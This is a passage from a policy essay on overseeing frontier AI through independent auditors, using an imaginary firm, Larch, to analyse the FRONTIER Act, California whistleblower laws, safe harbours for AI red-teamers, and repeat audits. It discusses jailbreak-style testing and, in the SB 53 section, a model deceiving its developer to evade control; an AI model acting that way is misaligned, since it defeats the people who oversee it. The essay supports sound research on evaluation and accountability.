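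The 72 hours and the seven days begin only when Larch reaches its conclusion. If Larch is afraid of the developer, it can postpone its conclusion by running another round of tests. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. A dated log of Larch's results would let an official see that Larch had strong evidence on day 60 and did not act until day 75.

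The bill itself requires the developer to reply to Larch's recommendations, but not to carry them out. It leaves the rules on when corrective action is compulsory to regulations. If Larch writes on day 21 that the new filter is inadequate, the under secretary will know by day 30, but the model can stay on sale.

The public would learn less than officials. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them. It may remove only what is reasonably necessary to protect things such as trade secrets, personal information and public safety. The under secretary and the federal and state attorneys general can start a review of the redactions, but Larch can't, even though it knows best what is missing. The duty to publish covers only the regular reports, so the public might not hear about the disabled filter until Larch's next one, up to six months later.

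### Keeping a licence after a model proves unsafe

If a model that Larch had verified proved unsafe, Larch could keep its licence only under the bill's exception for auditors that reported the flaw and recommended an adequate remedy. Larch would have to prove that it did both in a regular or supplemental report, and that the developer's inaction, not Larch's own work, caused the problem. Without the exception, Larch could lose its licence whether it had reported the flaw or hidden it, so the threat of losing it would give Larch little reason to report.

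The exception could be worth a lot to an honest auditor. In the earlier example, an adverse report cost Larch $2 million in expected future work from one developer. Losing the licence would cost Larch its IVO work for every developer. If it had three clients worth $5 million each, it would lose $15 million, so it would lose less on average by reporting honestly if the chance of discovery were above about 13%. With only one client, the chance would have to be above 40%. The threat of losing the licence therefore works best on auditors with several clients, but the bill covers very few developers.

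Someone still has to discover the concealment, and a hidden flaw might be found only after an attack, or never. The bill allows the under secretary to order extra assessments at any time to check earlier findings, which could make discovery more likely.

The exception may also fail to protect an auditor that reports a flaw but recommends an inadequate remedy. Suppose the developer installs the stronger filter as Larch recommended, and attackers get past that one too. Larch could lose its licence even though it reported the original flaw. Larch's safest course is therefore to recommend something drastic, such as withdrawing the model, even when a better filter would probably be enough.

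### False alarms and leaks

Cautious auditors might also send too many warnings. If four IVOs each filed a supplemental report every week, officials would receive about 200 a year and could easily miss the one that mattered. A developer might lose customers over a result that Larch would have withdrawn after another week of testing.

A false alarm would not stop a model by itself, because the secretary would have to determine separately that danger was imminent before issuing an order. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A mistaken referral would therefore mostly waste officials' time, whereas people could die if a necessary referral were never made. Regulations could reduce the waste by requiring auditors to state how confident they are and whether anyone has repeated the result. The regulations could also let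 auditors correct a warning without penalty.

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. Larch's reports might describe how to get past a safeguard before the flaw is fixed, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. The bill calls for a secure way to submit reports, and it exempts material given to the under secretary from the federal Freedom of Information Act. But the exemption does not cover state public-records laws, which might apply to copies in state offices. Congress could extend the exemption to those laws, and Larch could put the technical details in a confidential annex sent to fewer people.

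Withholding reports from the government altogether would be worse, because the developer would be the only judge of how serious its own flaws were. Officials might suppress a report about a company they favour. Sending copies to state attorneys general makes that harder but also makes leaks more likely.

### What the immunity clause leaves out

The bill would make licensed IVOs immune from claims for losses that arise from or relate to a catastrophic risk that has materialised. If criminals used a model Larch had assessed to release a biological weapon, the victims generally couldn't sue Larch for careless work. They could sue over death or serious injury only if they could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Even that claim would fail if Larch had followed the bill and the under secretary's rules.

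This deals with the fear that auditors will refuse to examine the riskiest models, but it also removes a reason to be careful.

But Larch has more reason to fear a lawsuit from the developer than from the victims of a catastrophe. Suppose Larch reports that a model is dangerous, customers leave, and no attack ever happens. The developer sues for its lost sales, claiming the report was false. The developer's loss came from the report, and no catastrophic risk has materialised, so the immunity clause does not appear to cover this claim, or a claim that Larch broke its promise of confidentiality. The words "relating to" are broad, but applying them to a catastrophe that never took place would be a stretch.

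Larch could also argue that the bill required it to report to the under secretary. A court would probably not enforce a contract that forbade what the law required. That defence would be weaker if Larch had spoken to a journalist or sent officials more than the bill required. Even if Larch were sure to win, a lawsuit could cost the twelve-person firm more than it could afford.

A better clause would protect any report an auditor makes to the authorities in good faith, whether or not a catastrophe follows. It would also require a developer that sues and loses to pay the auditor's legal costs. Developers could still sue over deliberate falsehoods or secrets leaked to competitors. The protection should also cover the firms that do the yearly compliance audits, since the present clause covers only licensed IVOs.

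### Protection for the people who do the work

Larch's managers might tell an analyst to leave a bad result out of the report. AB 1405, California's law on registering AI auditors, allows an employee who reasonably believes that the auditor is breaking that law to report this to the state attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or through the registry's complaints page. The auditor may not prevent such reports or retaliate for them. According to CalMatters' text of the law, accounting firms are exempt from several of its other rules but not from this one.

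Trade associations opposed this protection in a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), arguing that existing laws protected such employees and that a second set of rules would confuse people. They had a point, since California already protects employees who report violations of the law, and AB 1405 turns many of an auditor's professional duties into legal ones. The new rule mostly clarifies where the analyst should report.

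It does not cover an analyst who wants to report the developer. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have let auditors disclose a client's confidential information only in listed situations, such as in response to an official inquiry. Under that draft, Larch could have answered a regulator's question but would have had trouble volunteering a finding. The final law dropped the list, so whether Larch can volunteer a finding now depends mainly on its contract.

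California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), gives stronger protection to the developer's own employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law's rules for developers. They don't have to show that the danger is illegal. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must update them monthly on what the company is doing about the report.

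Not having to show illegality is important. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One of the 13, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

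Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the employees it covers. They need only show that their report contributed to the punishment, and the developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can also order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so.

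Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's protections before it passed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose principles influenced the law, had noted trade-offs in protecting contractors and other third parties, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). One trade-off is probably that developers have less control over how outside firms handle secrets. But outside evaluators now work inside developers' offices and may learn as much about a danger as employees do.

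Larch's staff might try to claim the protection anyway. SB 53 defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing certain risks but doesn't specify the employer, so the definition could cover a biologist at Larch who assesses those risks. But other parts of the law assume that covered employees work for the developer, and the removal of contractors also counts against this reading, so relying on it would be unwise.

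| Who makes the report | What it is about | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety employee | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | Strong, under SB 53 |
| Developer's other employees | A breach of the law | California's general whistleblower law |
| Developer's contractor | A catastrophic danger | None under SB 53 |
| Larch's employee | Misconduct by Larch | AB 1405, once Larch has registered |
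| Larch's employee | A danger in the developer's model | None under AB 1405, and doubtful under SB 53 |
| Larch itself | An adverse finding | None under either California law; limited immunity under the FRONTIER Act, if Larch is an IVO |

Larch can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services through the channel that SB 53 provides for the public. But most of these incidents involve harm that has already happened. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade control, which does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. A dangerous ability that Larch discovers before anyone misuses it would not usually qualify. The office must review reports from developers but does not have to review those from the public. Using the channel also does not release Larch from its confidentiality agreement.

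The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to expand the separate whistleblower proposals it is considering. A federal law that covered contractors would fill an important gap in protection for individuals. Larch's biologist could then speak without losing their job, but Larch could still lose the client.

### Dismissal after an adverse report

AB 1405, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all leave a developer free to dismiss an auditor, or not to renew its contract, because of an adverse report. AB 1405 regulates the auditor's conduct but not the client's reasons for ending the work. SB 53's ban on retaliation protects employees. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to have an IVO, but they could replace one IVO with another.

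The federal bill would at least make a dismissal less useful to the developer. Suppose the developer ends Larch's contract two days after Larch concludes that the model is dangerous. Larch would apparently still have to send its supplemental report within seven days, because that duty does not depend on the contract. The under secretary could also order another assessment and require a report from "a licensed IVO", which might even be Larch. Officials would notice the change within months, because the developer must name its IVO whenever it responds to a regular report.

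If the developer dismisses Larch earlier, when it has only a suspicious result, there may be nothing to report, and the developer would not have to explain the dismissal to anyone. Larch would also still lose the client's future work if it reported a finding, so the bill gives it more to lose by hiding a finding without reducing the commercial cost of reporting it.

States might then be unable to fill the gap. The bill's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would therefore bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party auditing. A state law against dismissing auditors for adverse findings would probably count as such an obligation. AB 1405 has a better chance of surviving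 because it regulates auditors. SB 53's protection for employees also has a better chance, though the bill doesn't expressly preserve either one.

Congress could borrow SB 53's burden of proof. A developer that dropped its IVO within a year of an adverse report would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so without the report. This would work fairly well for a sudden dismissal in the middle of an assessment, but less well when a contract ends, because the developer could invite other bids and point to a cheaper one.

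A fixed, non-renewable term would avoid arguments about motives. If Larch had to leave after four years whatever it reported, and the developer could remove it sooner only with the under secretary's consent, a clean report would not win Larch more work from that developer. Larch might still worry about its reputation with other developers. The rule would also regularly remove the auditor who knew the company best, which would be a serious loss if only two or three firms could do the job. Having an official assign IVOs, as California's AB 1 proposes for embedded evaluators, would avoid that loss because a good auditor could stay longer.

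## Safe harbours for researchers who have no contract

Independent researchers have no audit contract to protect them, and the whistleblower laws that protect some developers' employees don't cover outsiders. Developers' terms of service usually forbid things a tester needs to try, such as getting past a safeguard or drawing out hateful text. A developer can respond by closing the tester's account or suing. In the United States, laws against computer misuse and breaking digital locks might also apply.

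A legal safe harbour is a promise or rule that good-faith testing within stated limits won't lead to legal action. A technical safe harbour is a promise that such testing won't get the tester suspended or blocked, with a way to appeal. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to offer both. In March 2024, more than 100 people signed an open letter with the same request. Many of the paper's 23 writers test AI models themselves, so they would benefit from the protection they propose.

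### Facebook and the New York University researchers

Facebook had already cut off researchers who lacked such protection. Researchers at New York University ran the Ad Observatory, a project that studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them and its explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook's terms forbade automated data collection. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, the company told the researchers to stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. They also lost access to Facebook tools that they used for other research, including work on misinformation.

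Facebook said it was protecting people's privacy, as its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required. Within days, a senior official at the commission wrote that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and said the extension didn't collect information about the volunteers' friends.

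Privacy is a legitimate reason to restrict data collection, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can't ignore it. But Facebook decided for itself whether that reason applied to researchers who were investigating Facebook, and they had no neutral reviewer to whom they could show the code.

AI developers have even more control. Longpre and colleagues point out that people generally need an account to use a leading model, and nobody else sees its answers. The New York researchers could at least recruit volunteers who were already seeing the ads. The paper also cites a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X, formerly Twitter, because they feared a lawsuit, even though the company had not sued them.

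### Losing an account

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney had suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but they describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper. Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. The suspensions without refunds soon cost him hundreds of dollars. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

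A developer could also sue for breach of contract, but it would normally have to show its losses, which may be very small if a researcher only typed forbidden questions. Even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend, though. Midjourney changed its terms to warn anyone who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." That warning could apply to researchers, because they have to infringe copyright, or come close, to show that the model will do it.

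Fear of these consequences may also affect what people study. According to the paper, most of this research concentrates on models from Meta and OpenAI. Meta's Llama models are popular because anyone can download and test them without risking an account. OpenAI's are popular because they are capable, widely used and easy to reach through a programming interface. The company often enforces its rules loosely, but many researchers still hesitate to attack its models. Some researchers choose milder attacks than the ones that worry them most, and others wait to see what happens to whoever goes first. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers without connections at the companies also worry about their chances of getting a job there, a fear that a safe harbour can do little to ease.

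This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway, so it leaves out anyone who was frightened off. It also includes few cases that an outsider could check. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, a group that lobbies on security research, said real examples of chilled research would help win legal protection. Researchers who stay anonymous to protect their accounts can't easily supply such examples.

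### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access they have. Breaking it can be a crime, and a company can also sue, usually if it can show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, which may include the cost of investigating.

It is unclear how far the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who tricks a chatbot. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. That helps a researcher who pays for an account and types questions into the usual box. The researcher's position is weaker if the trick makes the model reveal another customer's data, because that data was off limits.

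A suspended researcher who opens a second account to finish a study may be taking a greater legal risk than they took with the original test. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a company broke the act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its connections.

In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its definition covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must try to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. The department gave extortion as an example of bad faith, so the policy doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet, even if they call it research.

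The policy has several gaps for AI testers:

- It restrains federal prosecutors, but the developer can still sue, and state prosecutors can apply their own laws.
- It is an instruction that the department can change, and it gives researchers no rights to enforce in court.
- It covers "security" research. Getting a model to reveal private data probably qualifies, but showing that it rates job applicants differently by race probably does not.

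The meaning of "authorized" could also change. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security were due to issue procedures in October 2026, and the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (August 2026) told readers to watch for any definition of the word in them, because courts would probably cite it.

A developer can remove much of this uncertainty by stating in advance that it authorises good-faith testing. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* says such a statement is essential because the law is unclear. HackerOne runs programmes in which companies invite people to report flaws, so it has a commercial interest in safe harbours, but the legal logic is sound. A company that has publicly authorised testing would struggle to sue a tester for unauthorised access, and a prosecutor would also find the case harder to make.

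### Copyright law and the 2024 request for an exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress was thinking of measures such as the encryption on a DVD. But copyright also protects software, so a developer might argue that a filter or an account block is such a measure and that a researcher who gets around it breaks the law. The developer could sue, and deliberate violations for commercial gain can be crimes.

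Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One already covers good-faith security research. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another so that researchers could look for bias in generative AI. In the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the council and a group of academics, represented by Longpre and Kevin Klyman, backed an exemption that would go beyond security to cover good-faith research into whether AI is trustworthy.

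The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Shira Perlmutter, who then headed the Copyright Office, accepted that trustworthy AI was important but thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to address the issue. She said the harms researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* gives a second reason: there was too little evidence that section 1201 significantly deterred this research. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these decisions, had supported the researchers.

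Perlmutter had a good point about the cause, because an exemption from section 1201 would not have stopped Midjourney from closing Southen's account. In refusing the exemption, the Copyright Office also indicated that common techniques for testing AI do not violate section 1201. *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, therefore treats the refusal as a partial success for researchers. A developer could still persuade a court that these techniques violate the section, but the Office's view would make that harder.

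In the next round, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and invites comments until March 2027. Any new exemption would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research looks likely to be renewed.

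### The 2024 proposal

Under the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, the developer and the researcher both take on duties. The researcher may investigate any behaviour of the AI system, including behaviour the usage policy forbids. The table gives the main terms.

| Part of the proposal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Legal safe harbour | The developer won't sue or threaten to sue. It treats the research as authorised under computer-misuse law, makes no claim under section 1201, and waives terms that would forbid the work. If somebody else sues the researcher, the developer will make known that the research was in good faith. |
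| Technical safe harbour | The developer makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account, even if the research is against its interests. It offers a research access programme with independent and timely review, hears appeals openly, and restores accounts it should not have suspended. |
| Researcher's duties | The researcher tests only the systems in scope, reports flaws promptly, and keeps the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The researcher must not disrupt systems or harm users, and must stop, report and delete any copies on coming across private data. |

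The protection depends on how a researcher behaves, so in principle it is open to anyone. But the developer also needs a way to tell a researcher's account from a criminal's during testing. The paper suggests letting universities, non-profits or government bodies decide who gets research access. Each would receive its own access keys, authorise its own researchers and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. A company might work only with a few friendly partners, so the paper proposes that a public research programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, help choose them.

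A company that won't share this decision could review cases afterwards instead. The paper's appendix sketches how that might work:

1. The researcher registers the project in advance, with names, account details, affiliation, timetable and the sensitive topics it will cover.
2. If the company's systems flag the account, staff look for a registration. If there isn't one, they can suspend the account.
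3. If there is one, they check that the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, that the forbidden requests match the plan, and that the researcher has followed the rules on disclosure.
4. If the company still has concerns, it can suspend the account and explain why to the institution or the project's supervisor.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

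Southen, an artist with no university affiliation, would apparently fail the third step. So would many journalists and hobbyists, who are among the people least likely to have other ways to get access. Accreditation would be an even worse way to vet them, because hardly any individual could meet requirements designed for auditing firms. A non-profit that vouched for unaffiliated researchers after reviewing their plans would suit this group better.

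Registration also reveals to the company what the researcher is looking for. A developer worried about a study of self-harm advice could improve that part of the model just before the study began, or change the answers given to the researcher's account. Improving the model would at least make the product safer, though the public might never learn about the original problem. Both would be harder if a university held the plans and showed them to the company only when an account was flagged.

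The proposal covers only what a company can promise. In many countries, generating sexual images of children is a crime even when the purpose is to test whether a model will do it, and a developer can't waive criminal law. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance on such tests and, where appropriate, to protect the people who run them.

### What seven companies offered in early 2024

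The paper also compared the policies of seven companies.

| Company | Legal protection for testers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users some reason when it blocked them | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
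| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allowed attacks on its model if testers reported the results at once | No | No | No |

OpenAI added academic safety research to its policy after reading a draft of the paper, so at least one company was willing to change its terms when researchers asked. The paper found the new wording somewhat ambiguous.

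Anthropic and Meta kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider removing this power the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. Testers have little reason to rely on the safe harbour if the company under investigation can read their results and then decide that they acted in bad faith.

### What has changed since

In January 2026 HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a set of standard terms that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts them treats good-faith AI research as authorised and promises not to take legal action over it. It also grants researchers limited exemptions from its own terms of service and supports them if others bring claims against them (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reported that the terms were meant to extend protection like that in the Justice Department's 2022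 policy to fields such as AI safety.

These terms come close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal but are much weaker on the technical half, since HackerOne's announcement mentions no promise to keep accounts open and no appeals process. An exemption from the terms of service might remove the company's reason for suspending a researcher, but an automated filter could close the account anyway. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but names no company that had adopted the new terms.

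The safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose an airline adopts it for a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model. The airline can authorise tests of its chatbot, but it can't stop the model's developer from objecting to attacks on the model. A researcher would need both companies to agree, and may not know whose model the airline is using.

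Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories with the riskiest models agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access after a model's release, and to publish criteria for choosing them. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing the findings, which rules out suspensions as well as lawsuits.

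In return, the evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse confidential user data, create a significant risk to public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws. Under that procedure, the company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days, about half the usual 90-day wait.

But the promise appears to protect only evaluators the company has admitted. Someone who never applied, or whose application the company rejected, is still covered only by the ordinary terms of service. The paper warned about this in 2024, when researchers had the impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes. The code is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

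Legislators have done less. The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for Congress to protect independent research on AI safety, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* calls a safe harbour a top priority for policymakers. Unlike company promises, a law would also bind companies that don't want to take part, and they couldn't withdraw it after an embarrassing finding. Latvia's defence ministry consulted until August 2026 on adding a safe harbour for researchers to the country's cybersecurity law, according to another issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). Such a rule may not cover someone who tests an AI model for bias or dangerous advice.

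### Where a researcher can report a flaw

All these schemes expect researchers to report what they find, but it can be hard to know where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that many AI researchers didn't know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, or couldn't tell which flaws belonged where. Google, for example, defined four categories of prompt attack but accepted only three in its main programme.

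The forms vary widely in how much they ask for. OpenAI's form on the platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, while one run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Anonymity matters to researchers who have broken the terms of service, because without a safe harbour, a report under their own name is an admission that could be used against them.

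A single flaw, such as a string of text that gets past safeguards, can affect models from several companies, and a researcher who finds one may have to fill in a separate form for each developer. *FLARE-AI* describes a tool that turns one set of answers into a standard report and can send it to several developers and public databases. The tool does not protect researchers from suspension or lawsuits, but it would help them prove that they had told the right companies, and when.

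Only one of the 12 systems in the survey gave guidance on child sexual abuse material. A tester who sends an illegal image as evidence may be committing a crime.

### Three testers

Suppose a doctoral student finds a string of text that makes a model write working malicious software. The student has registered the project through a university, confirms the result on a few examples, and never runs the software on anyone's computer. The student tells the developer and waits 90 days before publishing. A journalist with no institution finds that a chatbot encourages users who say they are teenagers to starve themselves, and publishes the conversations the same day. A fraudster uses a model to write emails that trick people out of their savings. When the developer closes the account, the fraudster claims to have been testing the model.

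| Protection | Student | Journalist | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary terms of service | The developer may close the account | The developer may close the account | The developer closes the account |
| The 2024 proposal | The student keeps the account or gets it back, and the developer doesn't sue | Doubtful, because the journalist gave no notice and did not register | None |
| HackerOne's terms | The developer doesn't sue, but may still close the account | Depends on the company's disclosure rules | None |
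| EU code | The developer neither sues nor closes the account, if it had admitted the student as an evaluator | None, unless the company had admitted the journalist and its procedure allowed immediate publication | None |

All these schemes are designed for people like the student, but a suspension could still do real damage if the student had a thesis to finish and the appeal took the full 30 days. A first decision within a few working days would be much better, with the longer deadline kept for difficult cases.

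The journalist's case is harder because the rule about waiting comes from software security, where publishing a flaw before the company fixes it tells criminals how to break in. That reasoning applies well to the student's string of text but hardly at all to the journalist's story, which readers can't use to attack anyone. Delaying the story would also leave parents unaware of the danger for up to three months. A better rule would require secrecy only for details that help someone cause harm. The journalist could then publish the conversations immediately, and the student could announce that the model had a serious flaw while keeping the string secret.

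Developers could object that early publicity encourages other people to look for the same flaw. For a flaw like the student's, that is a real risk, and it may be sensible to delay even the announcement for a short time. Developers could also say that a journalist who doesn't ask for comment may get the facts wrong. Giving the company a day or two to reply would deal with most errors. A tester who breaks the rules of a safe harbour hasn't necessarily broken the law. The journalist would lose the safe harbour's protection and be in the same position as any researcher who never had it.

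The fraudster is easy to reject because they registered nothing, reported nothing and robbed real people. A more careful criminal could borrow a student's university account, register a study of fraudulent emails and occasionally report a trivial flaw. To catch this, the company would have to notice that the account was producing thousands of finished emails when the study plan called for a few dozen.

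### Whether companies can recognise good faith

The main objection to safe harbours is that criminals will claim to be researchers if that claim is enough to keep an account. A researcher and a criminal may type exactly the same words, and the company can't see what either of them intends.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that among the accounts a company flags in a month, 50 belong to real researchers and 500 to people who falsely claim to be researchers. If the company believes every claim, it keeps 550 accounts open, and 91% of them belong to liars. If it believes only people who registered beforehand through a recognised institution, and 40 of the researchers and five of the liars did so, it keeps 45 accounts open and is wrong about 11% of them. But ten real researchers lose their accounts, probably the ones without a university.

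Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules, so anyone who misuses a model faces the same risk as before. This answer is convincing for the legal safe harbour, because a lawsuit comes after the event, when the company and the court can look at what the person did with the model's answers. A company that promises not to sue honest testers gives up only the ability to frighten them with the threat of a lawsuit.

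The reply is less convincing for the technical safe harbour, because a criminal who keeps an account for an extra week can do harm during that week. The paper's proposal would limit the damage by letting a company suspend a registered account first and settle the matter afterwards. The company can also leave its filters on, because a safe harbour has to protect the tester's account but doesn't require the company to provide dangerous answers. Someone testing whether the real product's safeguards work needs them in place anyway.

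The paper acknowledges that better evidence is needed about the trade-off between more research and more misuse. Companies could provide some of it by publishing, each year, how many accounts they suspend, how many people appeal on the grounds that they were doing research, and how many of those claims prove true. Outsiders could then see whether false claims are common enough to justify strict vetting.

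Someone still has to decide the doubtful cases. A company will find it hard to be fair to someone who has just embarrassed it, as Facebook's treatment of the New York researchers suggests. A university that vouches for its own student isn't neutral either, though its reputation would suffer if the student turned out to be a criminal. A small panel funded by several developers but appointed by none of them could hear appeals from everyone, including people like Southen. It would need access to the account's records, and the developer would have to accept its decisions.

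## Checking that accredited auditors report honestly

When an independent researcher publishes a flaw in a public model, other people with accounts can try to reproduce it. Hardly anyone can do that with a report from Larch, the imaginary testing firm, because Larch works on unreleased models and confidential documents. Someone with similar access therefore has to keep checking auditors after they are accredited. In Gujarat, only a second set of measurements showed how often certified auditors had filed false readings.

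### Repeating a sample of audits

The accreditor can have a second team repeat some of Larch's audits and compare the results. Suppose Larch conceals a finding in each of five audits, and the team repeats a tenth of all audits, picked at random. The chance that none of those five is repeated is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance of catching at least one concealment is 41%. If the team repeats a quarter of all audits, the chance of catching at least one rises to 76%.

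These figures hold only if the second team always finds what Larch hid. If it succeeds only half the time, the accreditor has to repeat many more reports to get the same result.

| Share of reports repeated | Chance of catching Larch if the second team always finds the flaw | Chance if it finds the flaw half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 23% |
| 25% | 76% | 49% |
| 50% | 97% | 76% |

Larch also decides about one report at a time, and each report carries only a 10% or 25% risk. In the earlier model, where Larch could lose at most $5 million, honest reporting was the more profitable choice only if the risk exceeded 40%.

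Sampling works badly when there are few developers. Suppose four developers each get two reports a year, and the accreditor repeats each audit with a probability of 10%. In 43% of years, it would repeat none. An auditor with a single client would need two and a half years to write five reports, and the client could release several models in that time. Finding nothing in a few repeats wouldn't prove much either. If a third of all reports concealed something, three repeats in a row would still find nothing concealed about 30% of the time.

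With only eight reports, though, the accreditor could repeat the work behind all of them. At the price Brundage and colleagues guess for a light audit, eight would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million a year, which is very little compared with what frontier developers spend on AI. Finding people to do the work would be harder. If only three groups can test for biological risks, they will end up checking one another, and each may go easy on the others in the hope of the same treatment.

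A cheaper method is to have a second team repeat a few tests from every report, chosen after the auditor has delivered it. The auditor then can't count on any report going unchecked. The second team should also add some tests of its own, because the report won't list tests the auditor avoided.

### When honest auditors get different results

An update to the model can change the result, so the second team needs the exact version Larch tested. Even with the same version, two honest teams can get different results by chance.

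Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 2% of the time. A team that asks 100 times has about a 13% chance of never seeing the dangerous answer. If two teams each ask 100 times, there is a 23% chance that only one of them sees it, and an accreditor that compared only their conclusions would then suspect an honest auditor.

The accreditor should compare how many dangerous answers each team found. If Larch found none out of 100 and the second team found two, chance could explain the difference, but it can't plausibly explain a gap between zero and 30. The second team may still have been more skilful. To check, the accreditor could ask Larch to rerun the test with the second team's exact questions. If Larch now gets the dangerous answers too, its original questions were probably too weak. If its records show that it had already asked those questions and left out the answers,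 that is more serious, and Larch needs to explain the omission.

It would help to know how often honest auditors disagree. Brundage and colleagues want someone to test whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They also want reports detailed enough that another auditor with the unredacted text and equal access could reproduce the key steps, except for techniques unique to the original auditor. This exception protects the auditor's methods from competitors, but the auditor could also use it to hide a weak test, so the accreditor would need to examine those techniques in private.

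### Repeats that a government can order

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill on licensing IVOs, would let the under secretary of commerce order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The under secretary could also order one to check whether a developer had carried out a recommended remedy, or to reassess the risk after an incident or a major change to a model. A developer that disobeyed such an order could face the same daily penalty as one that refused to give an IVO access.

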